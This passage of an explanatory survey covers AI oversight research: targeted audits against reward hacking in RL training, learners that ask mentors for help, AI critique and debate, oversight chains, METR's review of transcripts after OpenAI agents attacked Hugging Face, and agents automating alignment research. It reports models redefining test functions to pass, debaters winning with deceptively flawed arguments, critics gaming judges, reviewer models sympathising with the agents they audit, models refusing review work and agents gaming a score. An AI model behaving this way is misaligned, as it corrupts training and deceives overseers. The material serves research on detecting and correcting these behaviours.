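The drawback is the variance, which is (a − c)²(1 − p)/p. If a = 1, c = 0 and one attempt in four is audited, a caught hack scores −3 and the standard deviation is 1.7. If only 200 attempts per million are audited, a caught hack scores −4,999 and the standard deviation is 71. The average is still right, but a single caught hack would outweigh everything else in its update.

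### Audit Where Hacks Pay

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to spend a limited number of audits when a cheap check scores every attempt and a strong check is too expensive to run on all of them. They used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which calculates advantages from a group of K attempts at each task, as in the simple loop described earlier, but usually also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If k of the K attempts pass and the rest all receive the same failing score, each passing attempt has an advantage of

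√((K − 1)(K − k)/(K·k)).

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

Training reinforces a hack most strongly when it is the only one of the 16 attempts in its group to pass, nearly four times as strongly as when eight pass. If all 16 pass, none of them changes the policy. An audit therefore corrects the most when it catches a hack in a group with few passes. These groups also contained more hacks. Early in training, 55% to 63% of audits in them caught one, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

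The score for a caught hack matters as much as the choice of group. In one of the two test environments, a passing program scored a = 3.5 and a failing one b = 0.5. Suppose a group has four hacks that pass and twelve failures. The average score is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it and each failure 0.75 below. If the audit marks the hacks as failures, all 16 attempts score 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack the score 2b − a, here −2.5. The average becomes −0.25, so each hack is now 2.25 below it and each failure 0.75 above, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size.

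Their method has four steps:

1. The policy makes a group of attempts at each task, and the cheap check scores them.
2. The program sorts the groups by their number of passes, fewest first.
3. The strong check audits every passing attempt in the first group, then in the next, until it has covered a fixed fraction of all the passes. A random draw decides whether to audit the group that would exceed the budget, so that the average cost is right.
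4. Each caught hack receives the score 2b − a, and the policy trains on the corrected scores.

The researchers prove that this order minimises the average total advantage on hacks among methods that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof requires that the value of an audit never rises as the number of passes increases.

They tested it in two environments. In LeetCode, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs and could cheat by defining its own test function, which the grader then ran. The other was Countdown-Code, the environment Khalifa introduced, where a 3-billion-parameter model could change the target number in an arithmetic puzzle. Both models already hacked in about a quarter of attempts, and training continued for 40 steps. The audits covered 33% of passing attempts in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. With the same penalty and budget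 rule, the LeetCode results were:

| Passing attempts audited | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near zero |

The targeted method removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. It used about half as many audits as the random methods, because the audit budget shrank as the hacks disappeared. On new problems, the model trained with random group audits hacked 49% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for the model trained with the targeted method. The two models did not differ detectably in how many LeetCode problems they solved correctly. In a single Countdown-Code run, the model trained with the targeted method solved 5.3 percentage points more problems than the one trained with random group audits.

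Targeting the audit didn't help without the penalty. Checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46% when the audit only marked hacks as failures, but at 0.04% when it used the penalty score 2b − a. Even a full audit that only marked hacks as failures left hacking at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs.

Inverse-propensity weighting also reduced hacking in Countdown-Code to below 1%, but the resulting models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the targeted method. Another unbiased correction, which adjusts the advantages of whole groups, fell short by a similar amount. A full audit gave accuracy within about two points of the targeted method, which used 28% as many audits. Since all these corrections are designed to produce the same average update as a full audit, the researchers attribute the lower accuracy to noise in the partial estimates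 and the way the audits were distributed.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem for inverse-propensity weighting because it caps how negative an advantage can be, at about −2.5 in a group of eight, however large the penalty. Every other attempt in the group, including any uncaught hack, then gets a small positive advantage. Li and colleagues therefore left out the division in their main comparison. When they included it, 19% of attempts were still hacks.

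The method also needs to audit a substantial share of passing attempts. In LeetCode, it worked when it audited 20% of them, but at 10% hacking stayed at 40% to 45%. Raising the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% rate temporarily reduced hacking to 2%, but it climbed back to 45% as training continued. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about rare, severe fines. In one run, multiplying the corrections to the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 did work at the 10% rate.

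A team can partly predict whether an audit plan will work. The researchers added up the advantages that a plan would leave on hacks at the start of training. A negative total predicted that hacking would disappear, and a positive total predicted that it would persist. These predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers had recorded the prediction beforehand. The size of the total was less useful than its sign, and one plan with a better total trained worse.

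These experiments are the best evidence so far that a loop can unlearn a hack without a check on every attempt, but they used small models and short runs that began after hacking had appeared. It is too early to say that random audits always fail. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, auditing a random quarter of the answers was enough, possibly because the task was simpler or because their correction acted directly on the update.

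The strong check in both environments was also software that took little compute to run, and the researchers assumed it was reliable. If half of the million daily episodes pass, auditing 20% of the passes means 100,000 audits a day, which is too many for people to do. A second AI system might manage it, but like any reviewer it would miss some hacks, so the 200 human readings would probably be better used to check its verdicts. Some of the episodes people read should still be chosen at random, because groups with few passes are a poor guide to how common hacking is overall.

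### Learners that ask for help

A learner could also decide for itself when it needs a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted policy, if every plan has a worst case of zero or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

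Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove a safety result. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a company's backups. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability the agent initially gave to a world just like the real one except that all reward ends once E happens. If w is one in 1,000, a β of 99.999% keeps the risk to 1%. As long as the agent takes this grim world seriously, its worst case for any plan that causes E is zero. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it.

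The guarantee holds only if the real world and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers, and a computer can carry out the calculation only for very simple sets of models. E must also be simple enough for those models to detect, and the guarantee does not cover E once it has happened. The number of questions has no limit either. A probability of asking that falls as 1/√t goes to zero but still produces about 2,000 questions in a million steps, and the theorem allows slower declines. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for a learner that imitates a demonstrator. Its probability of asking also goes to zero, provided the demonstrator is among its models.

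Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a growth rate. They first prove that without further assumptions, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. If situations are points on a line cut into many short sections, each with its own safe action, a learner that rarely asks will have no information about most sections and must guess.

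This solution depends on similar situations having similar risks. If the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The learner takes the action that its best guess about the mentor's policy recommends, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It always asks if none of the mentor's earlier answers recommended that action in a nearby situation. Over T steps, its added chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

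In a follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to learners that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

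| Features n | Questions, 2024 result | Questions, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

These are upper limits for the worst case, so a real learner might ask far fewer questions. But with ten features, the 2025 limit allows questions on 43% of the first 100 million steps. Plaut and colleagues call the growth "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They think starting with existing data could slow it considerably, since the learner would no longer have to cover every kind of situation with questions.

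Both results also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody can yet do reliably. The guarantees only compare the learner with its mentor, so they help little if the mentor doesn't know what is safe. A person who has to judge a 200,000-token attempt may need help judging it.

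## AI help for the reviewer: critique and debate

An AI critic reads work before the human reviewer does and points out what seems wrong. Suppose a program of 2,000 lines has one fault. A reviewer working alone has to check every line. If a critic reports that line 1,340 gives the wrong answer for 29 February, the reviewer can run the program on that date and check the claim within a minute. Checking a reported fault is usually quicker than finding one, and it takes less skill.

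A reviewer helped by an AI critic may still miss whatever the critic misses, and has to sort real faults from imaginary ones. In 2024, OpenAI tried using a model called CriticGPT to criticise AI-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critiques of this kind helped people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes invented problems. It also cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but write work that is harder to criticise. It isn't obvious whether their skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their work.

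### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic adds, using AI models in every role. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argued its case without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. The score was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct solutions with its performance on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

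| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

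The critic made a clear difference in three of the five pairings, though the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. False approvals are the more useful error to remove from a training loop because they reinforce faults, whereas false rejections only withhold rewards.

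In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge was also far less likely to check anything after seeing the critic's opinion, and tended to treat the objection as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team can easily test its own critic and reviewer on work with known faults before relying on them. This test may well be more important for human reviewers than it was for the AI judges.

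Further rounds of argument between the proposer and the critic made no measurable difference. A single critique supplied nearly all the benefit.

### Debate over one step of a long computation

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for work too long or complicated for a human judge to follow even with a critique. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and training rewards whichever one persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that each system would expose the other's false claims, and that the argument would narrow to a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

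Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries. Alice says the closing balance is £8,214 and Bob says it is £8,178. The judge has time to check only one receipt. In each round, Alice and Bob state the balance halfway through the entries still in dispute. If they agree, the error is later, and if they disagree, it is earlier.

| Round | Balance after entry | Do they agree? | Entries still in dispute |
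|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Alice and Bob both accept that the balance after entry 699 was £3,115. Alice says entry 700 raised it to £3,199, and Bob says £3,163. The judge looks up the receipt, which is for £48, so Bob wins. Bob couldn't have won by disputing a correct balance, because the search would have ended at an entry that Alice had right.

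Each round halves the disputed part of the computation, so a dispute over a million steps narrows to one step in 20 rounds, and the judge checks only that step. The step could also be a human judgement, such as whether an expense was reasonable.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The paper argues that this result doesn't establish that a person could supervise AI systems that solve these problems, because it leaves out learning. Even if a correct answer can win under the rules, the debaters still have to learn to play that way.

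The 2018 result also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. They proved that an honest debater can win with a moderate (polynomial) amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. In the ledger example, Bob only needs to add up 1,024 numbers, and Alice can't change what is on the receipt, however much computing power she has. The judge inspects only a small part of the computation. However, these proofs cover a narrower range of problems than the 2018 result.

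### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob wins the ledger debate because he can work out every balance himself. Many arguments can't be checked this way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problem. One winning strategy was to build a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest one replied that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it. Barnes had fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but she got stuck on this one.

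Debate can fail when a dishonest debater makes a false argument and the honest debater can't find the error in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If the argument has 100 necessary steps and one hidden error, an honest debater who guesses has a 1% chance of sending the judge to the right step. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and rules for the dishonest debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which is hard if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

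The guarantee holds only for claims with a stable decomposition, where small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two further weaknesses. First, honesty wins on average over many questions, but not necessarily on each one. Second, Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but it may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways that make it hard to learn in training.

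Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, designed simpler rules for the same problems:

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true.
2. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one sub-claim to dispute.
3. They repeat this with the disputed sub-claim. After a fixed number of levels, d, a person judges the sub-claim that remains.

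In their example, Alice is defending a statistical assumption in a research paper, and both sides accept that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most 49 of them really support it, so Bob can work out how many of her sub-claims must be false:

| Papers Alice says support her | False ones, at least, if she is wrong | Bob's chance of picking one at random |
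|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

If Alice relies on 66 papers, Bob can check a few at random and will probably catch her, even if he doesn't know which ones are bad. If she relies on 50, a single bad paper would overturn the result and Bob would have to check them all, so the rules let him object.

The measure of sensitivity is a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity, which a computer can calculate from the way the sub-claims combine. Bob can always choose sub-claims so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. When two thirds of the papers supposedly support Alice, ρ is 4. Over d levels, Bob's chance of arriving at a falsehood is at least

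1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64. A 95% chance of catching Alice therefore takes about 190 debates, each ending with one human judgement. This is almost the whole daily budget of the team in the running example, but far less work than reading the full tree of 99³ (about 970,000) sub-claims. With five levels, checking one claim takes more than 3,000 judgements, or fifteen days' work.

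Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. An honest Alice never loses, so a single false sub-claim is enough to find her dishonest.

However, the theory assumes that human judgement is always right. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of being wrongly ruled against at least once in 190 debates. Having a second judge recheck each rejected sub-claim would remove most of these mistakes, as long as the second judge didn't share the first one's misunderstanding.

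Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge as a black box, a source of verdicts with no usable structure, because the number of judgements must then grow in proportion to ρᵈ. To handle more problems, researchers will have to use some knowledge of how people judge, for example that someone who accepts one claim will usually accept a similar one.

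The stability requirement is reasonable for a review of published evidence, but it excludes a lot of technical work. One false line can ruin a mathematical proof or a computer program. The ledger is just as fragile, and debate works there only because Bob can find the error. Debate does not cover fragile arguments with an error that neither debater can find.

In an online discussion, Irving listed the further condition that Alice must know how to answer her own sub-claims correctly. Without it, a mathematician could rewrite almost any problem to look stable by using evidence that no debater could produce.

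Debaters can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that framing affects how people interpret truthful evidence. A judge might check the right receipt and still misunderstand the company.

### Tests with human and AI judges

Many early successes of debate came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and debate helped partly because they quoted the relevant passages. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. In several experiments, including this one, judges did better with debate than with a single consultant. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything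 the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

The hidden-text results still matter for a fast loop because a reviewer with five minutes for a 200,000-token attempt can't read most of it. The text is effectively hidden, and a debater who quotes the right passage saves the reviewer hours. The weaker results with visible text are a better guide to work that is still hard to judge after a full reading.

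*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject.

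Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, so only about half of the gain is clear evidence that they learned something. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

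Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. Both started out far more accurate than the people and had less room to improve.

Groups of people did better still, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This could help against a debater that learns to exploit one judge's blind spot, provided the judges have different blind spots. Letting judges discuss the case was riskier. In panels of similar judges, judges in the minority who started with the right answer gave it up more often than those who started with the wrong answer corrected it, while in diverse panels the pattern reversed.

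Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need to know when the judge is wrong. It is less clear how a critic or an opponent would help with a short story, where the judge can't settle an objection by running a test. Ye and Benton didn't test either one on their stories and research plans, and reserved debate for work too difficult for any person to judge. Even their stand-in expert's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points out of 100.

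Irving thinks most experiments since Barnes's have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. A three-turn debate about mirror life leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden flaw. Good results from such debates are therefore weak evidence that debate would work against a more capable liar.

### Training with an opponent

A critic might be more valuable during training, when the policy has millions of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed throughout.

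The same model wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer:

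| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The improvement of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. On real work with no answer key, a team can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a policy that stays near its peak is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

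Training with debate was slower because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. When they made the judge even weaker, Alice hacked it sooner, but letting her reply to Bob's critique offset this.

Bob can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques became longer and longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words and penalties for exceeding them. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also concede that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, critics ended up winning through spurious objections.

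AI companies may already use parts of this approach. Li and colleagues mention a large training run for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticised proofs and another criticised the criticisms, which is close to debate. However, Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Chains of overseers

When the strongest model is too capable for a person to judge even with help, a chain of models may make oversight possible. In nested oversight, a person oversees a slightly stronger model, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. This resembles amplification, except that each overseer judges the next model instead of training it to imitate a team.

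Engels and colleagues studied these chains in 2025. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they measured how the probability of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and a model that may be misaligned. They rated capability by Elo and tested four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and wargames. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap. In all four games, the success rate fell as the overseen model became stronger.

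A chain works only if every link does. If five links each hold 90% of the time, the whole chain holds only 59% of the time. Shorter steps make each link more reliable but require more links, and a chain of ten links at 95% holds 60% of the time, which is hardly better. Halving the length of the steps is worthwhile only if it cuts each link's failure rate by clearly more than half.

### METR's review of 1,300 transcripts

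An investigation in the summer of 2026 had to rely on AI reviewers. OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to understand the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and many running to millions of tokens.

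Semafor compared the transcripts to roughly 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, one person reading full time would need about thirty years to finish them.

The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents often managed large teams of sub-agents, which searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, add that OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

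The investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated the reading to analysis agents, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which was also too much to read. The reports were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check them, but a quoted message or line of reasoning was difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

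They state three doubts about relying on these reviewers. The first is that errors can go undetected. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team didn't notice some of these mistakes for some time and expects that others remain. It believes a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

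Their second doubt is that GPT-5.6 Sol was biased, often adopting the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case, it made the analysis less accurate by suggesting that the first might have made the action sound too serious.

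METR also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, so copies of it were investigating other copies. METR's investigators didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

Their findings were better supported where they could compare the analysis with an independent record. To see whether important transcripts were missing, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also checked their estimates of when things happened against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They had no such record for questions about the agents' motives.

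METR still considers the help worthwhile, because nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without it. That seems right, though the counts are more reliable than the character sketches.

Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on a different set of METR transcripts, which people had already labelled for misbehaviour. When allowed to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). Two of the newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts with the prompt they were given.

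The loop in the running example makes a million attempts a day, so a reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them. If 100 attempts contain a hack and the reviewer catches them all, only about one flagged attempt in 500 is a real hack. A team that spends its 200 daily readings on flagged attempts would find a hack about every two and a half days, compared with every fifty days when reading at random, but it would still miss more than 99% of the hacks. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that current AI reviewers are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is but unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

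### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Yudkowsky, the critic of Christiano's amplification proposal, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. According to *Transcript*, by gustaf (2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

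Irving disagrees even though he isn't confident in today's methods. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said that no current method definitely works at scale and that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments. Human debaters can exchange points for hours, whereas current models lose accuracy and can't sustain a debate beyond a couple of turns. He thinks the AI companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring could work, but he calls it "very dicey".

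He particularly doubts that good behaviour in current models will carry over to much more capable ones. At Google DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. More capable models probably generalise better than Sparrow did, but nobody has data from a superintelligent model.

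Resolution plans to study that case in advance. Its researchers write mathematical models of debaters much more capable than people and design small experiments around the obstacles they expect. Irving hopes to show that one training method fails at a particular obstacle and another gets past it, so that companies can try the better one on their own systems. The results on stability are an early example of this kind of work, since they identify a class of problems where debate succeeds and a limit that no rules of the same type can beat.

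Yudkowsky's 2018 objection to amplification, that nobody involved understands the whole, also applies to debate. A judge who checks one receipt doesn't understand the accounts. This is harmless in the ledger example, because Bob follows the whole calculation and gains by sending the judge to the right entry. But if no debater can follow the whole argument, the judge may rule correctly on a step that doesn't matter. On this technical point, the two men seem closer than their raised hands suggest.

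Irving's optimism is about what people could still do. When his interviewer asked when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now". He thought one company would find this hard to do alone, but an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably achieve it.

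## Automated alignment research as a test case

The search for better oversight methods can itself become a fast optimisation loop. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and in its Fellows programme ran two experiments in which teams of AI agents did alignment research. The agents proposed methods, tested them and built on whatever scored best. People chose how to score the methods, and then had to judge results that arrived much faster than people could have produced them.

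### Weak teachers and strong students

The first experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the problem at OpenAI. They wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, so they let a small model take the person's place:

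1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. They train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done. Its performance is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

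PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so with the same teacher and a ceiling of 62%, a student that got 61.5% would also score 0.75.

A student model can outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model already knows a lot from its initial training, and the labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. In their tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a GPT-2-level teacher, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people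 would prefer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the teacher's quality limits the student's, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

Burns and colleagues point out that their student had the advantage of training on plenty of human-level work, whereas a superhuman model may never have seen superhuman work. Future models will probably also understand people very well, which could make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

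### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. People chose the teacher model (0.5 billion parameters) and the student model (4 billion), built the datasets, removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, and set up a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data.

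The agents decided everything else, including what to try, which small experiments to run first and when to commit to a full training run. They shared findings in a forum and could download each other's code.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods on the main task, predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

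The comparison somewhat favours the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and see the test score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set part of the search.

One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, starts by asking the untrained student for its own opinion of each pair of answers. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and combines the two opinions. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A on a kind of example where it is right 60% of the time, but the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the combined chance is

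(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%,

so the student trains mostly towards B. The trained student then supplies better opinions for another round. A person with some statistics can follow this and see why it might work.

The agents' best method also worked on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging computer programs, which was still double the human baseline. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging programs.

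The researchers then tried the Bayes' rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect that asking the model to give its opinions as a single letter was too crude. Anthropic's summary calls the Bayes' rule method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that reached 0.78, so the researchers may not have tested the 0.97 method at this scale.

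The vague starting directions helped the agents reach more than four times the human score. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a bit less than three times the human score. The agents did worse with more detailed instructions, which prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, than with no prescribed workflow.

### How the agents gamed the score

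The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning anything from the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted them:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it.
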